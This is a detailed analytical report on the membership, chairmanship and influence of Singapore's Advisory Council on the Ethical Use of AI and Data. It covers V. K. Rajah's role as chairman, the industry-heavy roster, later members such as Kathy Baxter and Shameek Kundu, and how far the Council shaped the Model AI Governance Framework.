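# Membership and chairmanship of Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data

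## How was the Council set up, and who chose its chair and members?

Singapore's government created the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data ("the Council") in 2018 to advise it on how companies should develop and use artificial intelligence. Companies were free to ignore the guidance that the Council helped to write. S. Iswaran, the minister responsible, announced the Council on 5 June at Innovfest Unbound, a technology conference in Singapore, and named V. K. Rajah, a former Attorney-General, as its first chairman (*Speech by Mr S Iswaran, Minister for Communications and Information*, 2018). IMDA published the full list of eleven members, including Rajah, on 30 August in *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The members first met on 30 November, according to IMDA's *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Advisory Council on the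 Ethical Use of AI* (2018).

The Council was to advise and work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes Singapore's digital economy and regulates telecommunications and media. IMDA also includes the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's data protection regulator. IMDA therefore received the Council's advice on restraint while also having the job of getting more companies to use AI. It treated these aims as compatible. In its fact sheet for the June announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), IMDA described consumer confidence as a condition for a healthy AI industry and stated its ambition to make Singapore a hub for AI.

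ITU News' *How Singapore aims to ensure consumer trust in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by the news service of the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union, explains why the government set up a council instead of drafting a law. Yeong Zee Kin, then the IMDA executive in charge of data innovation and protection, called legislation premature because the technology was young and companies had only begun to use it, so binding rules could stifle innovation. He also thought it unwise to put off the discussion until problems had appeared. The Council's recommendations would inform the government about possible approaches, including any need for regulation later. The government's position was the same in March 2020, when a member of parliament, Leon Perera, asked whether binding rules were coming. The Ministry of Communications and Information, MCI (2020), replied that it had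 no immediate plans for new AI laws and listed the Council among the measures it had taken.

### The remit and the two companion initiatives

The June fact sheet said the Council would consult companies' ethics boards about the issues that arise when businesses use AI and data, and consumer advocates about what consumers expect and will accept. It would also make investors more aware of the need to consider ethics before investing in businesses that develop or adopt AI. In addition, the Council would help the government to develop ethics standards and model governance frameworks, and to publish guidelines and codes of practice for industry to adopt voluntarily.

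In the ITU News interview, Yeong described two purposes for the Council, neither of which covers the government's own use of AI. One was to advise the government on legal, ethical and policy questions raised by data-driven technology in the private sector. The other was to help the government give businesses general guidance on limiting their risks and any harm to consumers.

IMDA presented the Council as one of three linked initiatives. The second was a discussion paper that PDPC published on the day of the announcement. Its two principles were that decisions made with the help of AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric. It also set out a four-stage framework for companies, which covered setting objectives, adopting internal governance measures, managing customer relationships, and using a method to assess risk and decide how far to rely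 on AI. PDPC had compiled the paper in consultation with government bodies and industry, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, was an early collaborator.

IMDA wrote the paper to frame the Council's deliberations and had a draft before the government had named any member except the chairman, which matters when judging the Council's influence. Yeong said that one of the Council's first tasks was to expand that draft into a model framework for industry. According to IMDA, the members discussed the paper at the November meeting, suggested many improvements to the draft framework and called for wider consultation on it. Singapore issued the first edition of the Model AI Governance Framework (the "Model Framework"), its voluntary guidance for companies that use AI, in January 2019, less than two months after that meeting.

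The third initiative was a five-year research programme at Singapore Management University (SMU). SMU won a S$4.5 million grant for it from the National Research Foundation and IMDA, through a competition that opened in January 2018 to all of Singapore's institutes of higher learning (SMU, 2018). The university's law school ran the programme through a new Centre for AI and Data Governance, launched on 24 September 2018 with the stated purpose of supporting the Council's work (SMU, 2018). In February 2020, MCI (2020) wrote in answer to a question from the member of parliament Murali Pillai that the Council was in turn giving guidance to the programme.

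That same answer is the fullest official account of what the Council did in its first year and a half. The ministry said the Council had gathered industry's views, advised on both editions of the Model Framework and contributed to two companion documents. These were the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), which companies use to check their own practices against the Model Framework, and a collection of company case studies. Pillai had asked a narrower question about the commercial use of data taken from people without their specific knowledge or consent, and the ministry did not address consent in its reply.

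By 2023 the government was describing the Council mainly as a way to communicate with industry and foreign counterparts. In April MCI (2023) told Parliament that it engaged both groups through "our Advisory Council" and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international forum. In a second answer in May, MCI (2023) repeated this and called the engagement regular. The ministry gave no meeting dates or recent recommendations in either answer.

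### How the government chose the members

According to the fact sheet, the Minister for Communications and Information would appoint the Council. It is slightly less clear who chose the chairman. IMDA announced Rajah's appointment without naming who made it, and Iswaran told the conference that Rajah had "kindly accepted our invitation". It seems safe to infer that the minister, or the government on his advice, chose the chairman as well.

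The government decided what kinds of members it wanted before it published any names. In June, Iswaran mentioned technology companies, users of AI and people who could speak for consumers and society. The August list broadly followed that plan, with executives from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba alongside Singaporean business leaders and others. In its August release, IMDA gave one criterion for selecting the eleven members, "their ability to contribute to the Advisory Council's objectives", and added that they came from diverse backgrounds. That criterion would fit almost any appointment, and it leaves unclear how IMDA weighed technical knowledge against seniority, or whether a company had to be using AI responsibly already before one of its executives could join.

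The fact sheet, the two ministerial speeches, the August release and IMDA's account of the first meeting do not mention an open call for candidates or a process by which companies and consumer groups could nominate someone. They also do not give a length of term or a rule on conflicts of interest. The title "inaugural Chairman" suggests that the government expected others to follow Rajah, but it gave no date for a change. Such rules may well exist in appointment letters or internal papers, since one would not expect to find terms of appointment in press material. For the SMU programme, by contrast, the government advertised a competition and the university described it.

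A conflict-of-interest rule would have been relevant to the Council, because several members held senior posts at companies that develop or use AI, and the guidance addressed such companies. A smaller possible conflict arose in 2019, when the Council invited the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, to suggest ways of bringing technologies such as AI into the workplace. Chan Heng Chee, who chaired the centre and was also a member of the Council, described the invitation in the preface to PDPC's *A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI* (2020). The centre had been researching the future of work since 2014 and was an obvious candidate, and the guide openly states both of Chan's roles. It does not explain whether the Council considered other institutions or whether Chan took part in the decision.

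### The planned expert panels

Under the June plan, the Council was also to help IMDA establish a Legal and Technical Expert Panel to support its work and a Panel of International Experts to provide views from abroad. By the end of August, IMDA's description was less specific. It wrote that the Council, supported by a secretariat, would be able to "tap on" technical, legal, ethics and international experts, as well as representatives of consumers and civil society. That could describe the same two panels or a looser arrangement in which the secretariat contacted people as needed.

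The official accounts contain no evidence that the panels met. The government's 2018 announcements name no panel members, and the ministry's February 2020 answer on the Council's work does not mention the panels. An undated web page, SMU Centre for AI and Data Governance's *Expert Panel*, may be a trace of them. It lists thirteen people, including Urs Gasser of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Andrew Murray of the London School of Economics, a senior state counsel from the Attorney-General's Chambers, and lawyers from Microsoft and the Singaporean bank DBS. The mix of legal, technical and foreign expertise resembles what IMDA had planned, and the centre existed partly to support the Council. But the page does not connect the panel with the Council, and research centres commonly have their own advisory panels. The page is therefore weak evidence that the planned panels were formed at SMU, and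 it gives no evidence that they met.

### V. K. Rajah as chairman

Rajah had a long legal career before he joined the Council. Most of its dates appear in *Masters of the Bench*, a listing by Middle Temple, the London barristers' society that made him an honorary member in 2014. He was managing partner of Rajah & Tann, one of Singapore's largest law firms, from 1986 to 2003. He became a judicial commissioner of the Supreme Court in January 2004, a High Court judge that November and a Judge of Appeal in April 2007. In June 2014 he became Attorney-General, the government's chief legal adviser and public prosecutor. He held that office until 14 January 2017, when he reached the retirement age of 60, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Appointment of Attorney-General and Deputy Attorney-General (November 2016)* (2016). He then became an international arbitrator in private practice, and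 was working at Essex Court Chambers Duxton when the government published the list of Council members.

Officials did not explain the choice of Rajah as chair. Iswaran said he looked forward to Rajah's leadership, and IMDA identified Rajah by his former office. The only criterion IMDA gave was a general one that it applied to all eleven members.

The value of having a former judge and Attorney-General as chair therefore has to be inferred, but the inference is fairly easy. The Council's brief mixed law with ethics, and its members included competing technology companies as well as people meant to speak for consumers. An appeal judge has practice in hearing opposing parties and giving reasons that both can follow. A former Attorney-General knows how ministries work and could tell members where the law already bound them, which is useful for a body whose output was voluntary. According to his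 affiliation on the official list, Rajah also had no post at a company selling AI, so he had no obvious commercial stake in the discussion. However, he had left high public office less than a year and a half before he accepted the invitation, and an outsider might reasonably wonder how far he would press the government in public. The official biographies also don't list any technical work on AI.

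As chairman, Rajah publicly supported the government's AI guides. Singapore issued ISAGO and the second edition of the Model Framework at Davos on 22 January 2020. The minister and Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum presented them at a press conference, and Rajah contributed a statement to IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020). He called for the public sector, companies and citizens to build trust in AI together, urged organisations to use the guides and said the Council was "proud to be part of this journey". He did not say which parts of the documents came from the Council.

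Rajah gave more of his own views in the foreword he signed for the job redesign guide, which IMDA, PDPC and Chan's centre launched on 4 December 2020. He wrote that people were understandably anxious about AI because it could take over decisions as well as routine tasks, and that the pandemic had compressed years of technological change into months. He said employers had to build trust with their workers by anticipating these worries and helping them adapt, which he called "an uncompromising priority". He also said the guide did not pretend to have all the answers.

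On 14 July 2021 Rajah was a moderator at the ATxAI Conference, an online event on AI governance. Asia Tech x Singapore (2021), the technology event that hosted the conference, still listed him as the Council's chairman. IMDA and PDPC organised the conference with the National University of Singapore, and PDPC's *ATxAI Conference 2021* (2021) advertised speakers from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Sony and Telenor, and policymakers from France and the United Arab Emirates. One question for the first panel, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxAI Conference* (2021), was whether strong governance always means compliance and cost. On all three occasions Rajah spoke through a publication or event of the agencies his Council advised, a setting that favours endorsement. He may have argued more sharply in the Council's own meetings, but IMDA's release on the first meeting attributes no view to him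 or any other member.

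## Who sat on the Council, and how did its membership change?

Eight of the Council's eleven original members worked for companies. An annex to IMDA's release of 30 August 2018 lists the names and posts of all eleven, including Rajah. The annex does not sort the members into groups, so the last column below groups them by employer.

| Member | Post in August 2018 | Kind of employer |
|---|---|---|
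| V. K. Rajah (chairman) | Essex Court Chambers Duxton | Private legal practice |
| Jenni Aldrich | Asia Pacific Vice President of Legal, Google | International technology company |
| Amit Anand | Co-founder and Managing Partner, Jungle Ventures | Investment |
| Chan Heng Chee | Chair, Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities | University |
| Chen Wei | Chief Operating Officer, Social Credits | Smaller company |
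| Chia Song Hwee | President and Chief Operating Officer, Temasek International | Investment |
| Andreas Ebert | Worldwide National Technology Officer, Office of the CTO, Industries, Microsoft | International technology company |
| Piyush Gupta | Chief Executive Officer, DBS Group | Banking |
| Hamidah Aidillah Mustafa | Founder, Parrot Social | Smaller company |
| Peter Ho | Chairman, National Supercomputing Centre Steering Committee | Public body |
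| Sara Yu Siying | Vice President, Deputy General Counsel and Partner, Alibaba Group | International technology company |

The same eleven people were on the Council when it first met that November. The caption to a group photograph IMDA released from the meeting lists all eleven and Janil Puthucheary, the senior minister of state who attended for the government.

International technology companies had three seats, and so did banking and investment. Gupta ran DBS, Singapore's largest bank. Chia was president of Temasek International, part of the state-owned investment company Temasek, so his seat was only loosely a private-sector one. Anand's firm, Jungle Ventures, provides venture capital. The choice of two investors makes sense because IMDA wanted the Council to persuade people who fund AI businesses to think about ethics first. Chen and Hamidah came from smaller companies, Chan held a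 university post, Ho held a public post, and Rajah was an arbitrator in private practice.

Of the three members from international technology companies, those from Google and Alibaba held legal posts, and only Ebert, from Microsoft, had a technology role. Lawyers were a reasonable choice for a body advising on legal and ethical questions, and they would have known what their companies could promise. But part of a company lawyer's job is to protect the company from liability and costly rules, which takes a different skill from knowing how an AI system fails. None of the eleven listed posts was in AI research.

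Members from Singaporean businesses held higher positions than those from foreign ones. Gupta could change how his whole bank used AI, and Anand and Hamidah had founded or co-founded their companies. Aldrich and Yu were senior, but each worked within one department of a very large foreign group. If the government hoped that members would apply the guidance in their own companies, it had a better chance with the local ones.

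### Who spoke for consumers and society?

In June 2018 the government promised that the Council would include "representatives for consumer interest", according to PR Newswire's copy of the announcement, *Singapore Implements Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives*. By August IMDA's wording was "advocates of social and consumer interests". A representative normally answers to an organisation, which an advocate need not do. The change may just be loose drafting, but the August wording fits the membership better because none of the listed posts is in a consumer association or a trade union.

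IMDA did not label any individual as an advocate, so the advocates have to be identified by elimination. It described the other members as international leaders in AI, naming Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, and as leaders of local companies keen to use AI. Gupta and Chia clearly belong with the local companies, and Anand probably does too. That leaves Chan, Ho, Chen and Hamidah as possible advocates, and perhaps Rajah, although IMDA introduced him separately as chairman.

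Chan is the most plausible advocate of social interests because of her centre's research on the future of work. Ho's listed post concerned national computing infrastructure, which serves a public purpose but has little to do with consumers.

It is harder to tell whether Chen and Hamidah sat on the Council as advocates, as leaders of small local companies that wanted to use AI, or as both. IMDA did not describe the work of their companies, Social Credits and Parrot Social, and the word "social" in the names does not show that either person campaigned for the public. If IMDA's plural is taken literally, at least two members were advocates, but only Chan's post offers much support for the label.

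At the first meeting, Puthucheary thanked a mix of "tech giants, companies large and small, users, academia and government". He did not mention consumer advocates, although IMDA did elsewhere in the same release. By "users" he more likely meant companies that use AI than members of the public, since a 2020 IMDA fact sheet described the members' companies as "both providers and users of AI technologies".

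The government did appoint people from interest groups to another advisory body in the same field, the Data Protection Advisory Committee, which advises PDPC on Singapore's personal data law. PDPC's undated *Profiles of Advisory Committee Members* lists Lim Biow Chuan, a member of parliament and president of the Consumers Association of Singapore. It also lists Patrick Tay, assistant secretary-general of the National Trades Union Congress; K. Thanaletchimi, president of the Healthcare Services Employees' Union; a senior official of the National Council of Social Service; and the president of a small-business association.

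Suitable people therefore existed, and IMDA's own data protection arm knew how to find them. The comparison is limited, though, because the profiles mention an election in July 2020, so PDPC wrote or revised them well after the government had chosen the Council. The committee was also larger, with 19 people listed, and it advised on a binding law that covers almost every organisation in the country. The Council's guidance was voluntary and aimed at companies, which may be why the government chose mainly people from companies.

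IMDA also expected the Council to consult representatives of consumers and civil society from outside its membership. Consultation gives them some influence, but less than a seat would. A consumer association can bring evidence from the complaints it handles, and its president can tell its members if a council ignores them. Someone consulted from outside can do some of this, but has no part in settling the final advice.

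### Who joined after 2018?

Official sources contain little about individual members after the first list. IMDA's *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020), a fact sheet for that year's parliamentary budget debate, still puts the Council's membership at eleven, including "advocates of social and consumer interests", but does not name them. The membership may have changed even though the total did not, because the minister could have replaced one person with another.

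Chan was still on the Council in December 2020, when she signed the preface to PDPC's job redesign guide as a member. The photograph from November 2018 is the last firm evidence in the official material that the other nine ordinary members were serving.

Two people who were not on the first list later appear as members. One is Kathy Baxter, who leads work on responsible AI at Salesforce, an American business software company. The earliest dated reference to her membership is from 26 July 2022, when EqualAI (2022), a non-profit that works to reduce bias in AI, announced that she was joining its board. The announcement cited the council as an example of her service on ethics advisory bodies.

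Baxter confirmed her membership in a July 2024 interview with Tech Brew, *Salesforce's principal AI ethicist on the state of AI regulation worldwide*, saying she was on the Council "as well as part of the AI Verify Foundation", the non-profit that IMDA set up to develop tools for testing AI. This is the best evidence of her membership, since she was speaking about her own current work. She said she came to advise the US National Institute of Standards and Technology after reading its draft framework on AI risk, finding it unusable and offering to help, but she did not say how she joined the Council.

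The second newcomer is Shameek Kundu, a former chief data officer of Standard Chartered Bank. In July 2022, when he was at TruEra, a start-up that tested and monitored AI systems, he briefed journalists for the National Press Foundation, an American organisation that trains reporters. The foundation's biography of him lists membership of the "Singapore Government's Advisory Council on Data and AI Ethics". The name is slightly wrong, but it almost certainly refers to the Council, because the biography separately lists the obvious alternative, the central bank's steering committee on fairness and ethics in AI.

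Neither source gives a joining date for the two. All eleven original members attended the first meeting, so the two could have joined at any time after November 2018. Kundu spoke at the ATxAI Conference in July 2021, where Rajah moderated a different panel. In an article for IMDA about the event, *The building blocks of trustworthy AI*, Ong (2021) identified Rajah as chairman of the Council but described Kundu only by his post at TruEra. Kundu may have joined the Council later, or Ong may have thought the TruEra post more relevant.

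The sources that mention Baxter and Kundu, who had joined the Council by July 2022, do not name anyone who stepped down. At least two original members must have left by then if the Council still had eleven seats, but the government may have enlarged it without anyone leaving. The first list is therefore not a reliable guide to membership after 2020.

Unlike most of the first members, Baxter and Kundu both worked full-time on making AI systems safer or fairer. Baxter had trained in engineering psychology and had done user research at Google, eBay and Oracle before joining Salesforce. Kundu had used AI inside a bank and then helped to sell tools for checking it. Their appointments gave the Council some practical expertise that the posts on the 2018 list do not show, but two people are too few to establish a change in how the minister chose members. Neither was an obvious consumer representative.

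### Why the biographies are weaker evidence

An official list comes from the body that makes or announces the appointments and covers every member on a given date, so Baxter's absence from IMDA's list is good evidence that she was not a member in August 2018. The person or their employer usually supplies a biography and chooses what to include. Event organisers then copy it, sometimes for years, without checking whether each position is still current.

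Kundu's 2025 biography does not establish that he was still on the Council that year. According to SCAI's *Shameek Kundu* (2025), a profile dated 26 April 2025 on the government's website for the Singapore Conference on AI, he "serves on" the AI and data ethics advisory council. Singapore FinTech Festival's *Shameek Kundu* uses the same sentences, so the organisers probably received a standard text from him or his office, which may have been written much earlier.

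A third account, the OECD's undated *Shameek Kundu*, says he "has served on" the Singapore body. The same sentence mentions his work for a Bank of England forum on AI, which the National Press Foundation had already described in the past tense in 2022. This hints that he had left the Council, but "has served" is also a normal way to describe a current post.

### How long was Rajah chairman?

Rajah was chairman for at least three years, from the announcement in June 2018 to the ATxAI Conference in July 2021. Ong called him chairman in IMDA's account of the conference. IMDA worked directly with the Council, so it is unlikely to have got the title wrong.

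Rajah may have remained chairman for much longer. The later sources on Baxter and Kundu do not mention a chairman. In August 2025 he spoke at an arbitration symposium in Singapore, and his biography for the event, the International Bar Association's *VK Rajah*, does not mention the Council. It covers his years as a judge and as Attorney-General and his vice-presidency of the ICC International Court of Arbitration. The symposium had AI in its title, which would have been a natural reason to mention the Council if he still chaired it. But his own panel was about appointing arbitrators, and the biography leaves out almost everything unrelated to law. The omission is therefore very slight evidence that he had left, and it does not indicate when.

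### The Council's later status and the AI Verify Foundation

The Council still existed in 2023, when the ministry told Parliament that it was using the Council to engage industry. Baxter's interview is evidence that it still existed in July 2024. That same month the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, updated the Council's entry in its database of AI policies. The entry has a start date of 2018 and no end date.

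The blank is only mild evidence that the Council was still active, because it could equally mean that nobody had filled in the field. The entry also gives the number of members as eleven, but it repeats IMDA's August 2018 description almost word for word, so it cannot confirm the Council's size in 2024. According to the entry, the Council reports to a ministry and its reports are not public, so a long public silence would be expected even if the Council met often.

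By this time IMDA could also work with AI companies through the AI Verify Foundation. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Communications and Information, announced the foundation in June 2023, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023). It brings companies and software developers together to build open-source tools for testing AI systems. IMDA owns it outright, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Building trust through ethical AI*.

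Many of the same employers were involved in both the Council and the foundation. The foundation began with seven premier members, which were to set its strategic direction. The Edge Singapore listed them as IMDA, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, Temasek's AI centre. DBS joined as one of more than 60 general members. Google, Microsoft, Temasek and DBS, which all had people on the 2018 Council, were therefore connected with the foundation from the start, as was Baxter's employer. Alibaba was not among the premier members.

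The two bodies had different formal roles. Companies join the foundation and contribute to shared software and testing methods, while the minister appointed individuals to the Council to advise on policy, including whether Singapore might need new rules. The foundation could take over much of the Council's contact with industry without replacing its policy advice. IMDA may have wanted both, and in 2024 Baxter described them as separate commitments.

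Her later biographies describe her membership differently. Stanford Law School's *Kathy Baxter*, an undated profile, lists her as a member of both the Council and the foundation. The World Economic Forum's *Kathy Baxter*, on a page with a 2025 copyright notice, lists her instead as a member of "Singapore's AI Verify Foundation Advisory Council" and does not mention the original Council. This could mean that she had left the Council, or that the foundation's advisory council had replaced it. It could also be an editing mistake, since someone shortening the Stanford text could easily have combined the two names.

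Baxter's profiles on the forum's website call for some caution because at least one was evidently out of date. The Chinese-language site lists her as a senior adviser to EqualAI, while the Japanese-language site places her on EqualAI's board. Both profiles name only the foundation's advisory council, so the change was probably deliberate or at least went uncorrected, but they cannot show what happened to the original Council.

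Baxter's interview is the last reasonably firm evidence that the Council was operating, and Kundu's 2025 biography is a weaker sign that it continued for another nine months. Neither shows whether it was still meeting in 2026. A dated membership list or a notice of dissolution from IMDA or the ministry would settle the question.

Kundu's position also matters for the Council's independence. By April 2025 he was executive director of the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA owned. If he was still advising IMDA through the Council then, he would have known the agency's testing work in detail but been poorly placed to criticise it.

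## Did the mix of members shape the Council's advice?

The members probably influenced the details of Singapore's AI guidance more than its direction. The government had chosen voluntary guidance, and PDPC had written down the main principles, before anyone except Rajah joined the Council. PDPC and IMDA published the resulting guidance under their own names and did not mark which passages came from the Council, so the members' influence is hard to determine more exactly.

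The official record of the advice is short. According to IMDA, members at the first meeting suggested changes to the draft framework and wanted wider consultation on it. PDPC then opened the first edition of the Model Framework to public comment, and Rajah said in IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* that the Council would review the comments and propose improvements for the next edition. MCI later said the Council had advised on both editions and contributed to ISAGO and the book of company examples.

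Only the Council's call for consultation is specific enough to compare with what the government did next. The Council, made up mostly of executives, asked the government to hear from more people, and the government did. PDPC may have intended to consult anyway, since it had offered its original paper as a basis for discussion.

### What the guidance asks of companies

PDPC built the Model Framework on the two principles of its discussion paper: explainable, transparent and fair decisions, and human-centric AI, which means putting people's well-being and safety first. In the second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the agency turned these principles into advice in four areas:

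- internal governance, such as deciding who in the company answers for an AI system
- the level of human involvement in decisions
- operations, including the quality of data and the upkeep of models
- communication with customers, staff and others whom the system affects

The advice on human involvement sets out the most specific method. A company estimates how likely a decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, then picks one of three levels of oversight. A person can make every final decision, as a doctor does when AI only suggests diagnoses; a person can supervise the system and take over when something goes wrong; or the system can act alone. In PDPC's example, an online shop doesn't need a human to check its food recommendations because a poor one does little harm. The company makes these estimates itself, and what counts as harm depends on its business.

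Much of this advice was already in PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018).

| Feature | Discussion paper, June 2018 | Second edition, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "Light-touch" governance and voluntary codes | Voluntary guidance |
| Principles | Explainable, transparent and fair decisions; human-centric AI | The same two |
| Human oversight | Three levels, chosen by probability and severity of harm | The same method, with a clearer account of supervision and further factors such as whether harm is reversible |
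| Main parts | Objectives, internal governance, consumer relations, risk assessment | Internal governance, human involvement, operations, stakeholder communication |
| Examples | Short, mostly hypothetical illustrations | Named companies, plus a separate book of cases |

The Council could therefore have influenced the arrangement, the examples and many smaller points, but it did not originate the principles or the method for setting human oversight. Some companies had also commented before the Council existed. PDPC thanked 13 public bodies for feedback on the paper, along with Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon Web Services and BSA, a trade group for software companies. Microsoft gave feedback on this first draft months before one of its executives joined the Council.

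DBS, Google and Microsoft, which all had people on the Council, also appear in later documents. IMDA wrote ISAGO with the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and drew on more than 60 organisations. It named nine of them, including all three companies. PDPC's first *Compendium of Use Cases* has a chapter on how DBS used AI against money laundering, and Google and Microsoft appear in *Volume 2*.

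These overlaps are weaker evidence of the Council's influence than they look, because companies without a seat also contributed. HSBC and Visa have chapters in the first book, though neither had an executive on the 2018 list. PDPC thanked 38 contributors for feedback on the second edition, and only DBS, Google, Microsoft and Temasek had employed an original member when the Council began. Salesforce and Standard Chartered commented on both editions, years before the earliest known references to Baxter and Kundu as members.

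### The job redesign guide

Of the Council's members, Chan Heng Chee has the clearest link to a publication, because the Council's invitation to her research centre led to the job redesign guide of December 2020. The guide covered part of the subject of AI's effect on employment, which PDPC had left out of the Model Framework.

The centre's main idea was to analyse tasks instead of whole jobs. PDPC explained in the guide that AI would probably remain specialised for the foreseeable future, so it would change work one task at a time. General-purpose AI models have since made that premise less certain. Under the guide, an employer first breaks a job into tasks and judges which ones AI could affect and when. It then decides whether AI should do each task, assist a person with it or not be used. It asks managers and employees which tasks they value, sets a timetable, and recombines the tasks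 into a new job.

For example, the centre divided an information security analyst's job into 11 tasks. AI was likely to affect how the analyst monitored virus reports and assessed risks, which could leave more time to help individual users. But relying on AI for monitoring could also make staff less alert to threats. An employer would miss that trade-off if it only asked whether AI could replace the analyst.

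The choice of member plausibly did affect the output here. Chan's centre had its own database of tasks and had already worked with an AI software company, a think tank and four global companies to analyse eight occupations. A council without Chan might have invited another institution and received a different method. Her influence came through her centre's expertise, and she need not have won an argument in the Council.

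The guide also has limits that suit employers. PDPC said it was not suggesting that companies should use AI in ways that ensure no one loses a job, or that they have a moral obligation to avoid layoffs. The guide does not cover the ethics of hiring and firing, or how to help displaced workers find jobs. Its advice is still fairly considerate of workers. PDPC said employers should consult staff about which tasks to automate and can consider working with unions throughout. It also warned of a rift if a company became more productive while its employees faced stagnant wages or heavier workloads.

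A union official on the Council might have opposed the statements about layoffs. The National Trades Union Congress, the country's union federation, gave feedback on the guide, as did Alibaba, DBS, Google and Microsoft. PDPC thanked them without describing their comments, so it is unclear whether the federation objected unsuccessfully or accepted the limits as reasonable for a guide of this kind.

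### Was a council of executives a good choice?

The best reason for appointing executives is that voluntary guidance is useless if companies ignore it. Executives know which measures their staff could carry out and can try them in their own businesses. Rajah encouraged companies to pilot the first edition and report back. DBS, Google and Microsoft later supplied worked examples, which are probably more useful to another company than a general call for fairness.

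There is some evidence that organisations used the Model Framework, but it is promotional. MCI told Parliament that a wide range of organisations was using the framework but gave no number. IMDA published testimonials from adopters, including Ngee Ann Polytechnic, which credited the framework with helping to make its admissions chatbot reliable. These statements show that some organisations used the guidance, but not that customers were treated better or that the Council's members had persuaded anyone to adopt it.

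Several members were advising on guidance for their own employers, which could have biased their advice even if they acted in good faith. A bank executive knows much more about what an extra check would cost than about how a wrong decision harms a rejected borrower. Representatives from consumer associations and unions could have corrected for that, but the Council had none.

The advice on algorithm audits, in which specialists examine how a system works, shows why the objection deserves attention. In June 2018 PDPC wrote that well-executed audits could increase consumer trust, although it also mentioned commercial confidentiality. By January 2020 it advised audits only when a regulator asked for one, or when a supplier had to help a customer answer a regulator. It told companies to weigh the expense and protect trade secrets.

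A company with a valuable algorithm would welcome that narrower approach. There are also good reasons for it, since audits are costly and most people could not understand the reports. Apple and Facebook, neither of which had an executive on the 2018 list, also commented on the second edition. The change is consistent with the worry about industry influence, but nothing in the two documents links it to the Council.

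### Criticism from outside industry

Some of the most detailed public criticism came from nine volunteers who called themselves the Non-Profit Working Group on AI. They included AI researchers and members of two Singaporean non-profits, DataKind SG and Effective Altruism SG. One contributor worked at SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance. On 26 June 2019, the group answered PDPC's call for comments with its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"*.

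The group supported the project but noticed that PDPC's acknowledgements in the first edition named only corporations and trade organisations. It urged PDPC to seek out academics and civil society, and to consider citizen juries, in which ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate. It was criticising the consultation, not the Council's membership. The criticism may have been slightly too harsh, because Iswaran wrote in the foreword to PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) that academics had taken part, though the acknowledgements named none.

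The group also objected to the content. It thought "human-centric" was so vague that a company could apply it to almost anything, including cigarette advertising based on a close understanding of smokers. It wanted companies to check off-the-shelf AI software, which PDPC had left outside the framework. It also warned that a company was less likely to spend time and money on safeguards if it believed its rivals were ignoring them.

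PDPC thanked the group by name in the second edition, along with LawTech.Asia, a law and technology organisation that had also sent comments. PDPC did not say there which suggestions it had accepted, though it may have responded more fully elsewhere.

Some of the revisions resemble what the group requested. It had asked PDPC to rename the section on "AI decision-making models" to refer to human oversight, and PDPC changed the title to refer to human involvement. PDPC also added outputs such as predictions and recommendations to its definition of AI. But it kept the exclusion for off-the-shelf software and its short explanation of "human-centric", and it did not add the explicit statement of companies' social responsibility that the group wanted among the framework's objectives.

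The changes that match were mostly clarifications, while meeting these unmet requests would have required companies to do more. A business-heavy council could have produced that pattern, but so could a regulator anxious to get companies to sign up. Other respondents may also have asked for the same clarifications.

### The question about data taken without consent

In February 2020, Murali Pillai asked in Parliament about data that companies take without people's specific knowledge or consent, a subject on which consumers and companies could easily disagree. MCI's answer did not address consent, say whether the Council had discussed such data, or explain why it might not have.

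The ministry wrote the answer, so the omission is not evidence that company members kept consent off the Council's agenda. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act already governs how organisations collect and use personal data, and PDPC has a separate advisory committee for that law. The ministry may have thought the question belonged there, although it could have told Pillai so. The answer does show that the ministry wanted Parliament to judge the Council mainly by the help it gave companies.

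### Would other members have given different advice?

The mix of members probably did not shape the Council's advice on the main choice, between voluntary guidance and law. IMDA wrote voluntary adoption into the Council's remit in June 2018, before the government named the other ten members. Members could still have recommended legislation, since the government had said their advice would inform any decision to regulate. But a council with more consumer advocates would have started with the same assignment and the same draft.

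The government also had its own reasons for avoiding a law. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) connect the voluntary approach with Singapore's pro-business politics and preference for consensus. They also point to IMDA's role as both regulator and promoter. A small country that imports technology, they add, benefits from avoiding conflict with American, European and Chinese rules. The government can also legislate quickly if needed, which makes waiting less risky. All three work at SMU, which hosted the research programme linked to the Council, but they question whether voluntary measures will provide enough accountability as generative AI spreads.

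Singapore's policy also continued after the Council's membership changed. Baxter and Kundu had joined by 2022, but Allen and colleagues still found no general AI law in 2025 and no sign that one was coming soon. This is only modest evidence that membership made little difference, because both newcomers also came from companies.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore published its own principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms on 12 November 2018, more than two weeks before the Council first met. Singapore could evidently produce this kind of guidance without the Council. However, the authority had worked with a committee of financial companies, which could draw on PDPC's discussion paper. This comparison is therefore little evidence of whether a body with fewer industry members would have written something stricter.

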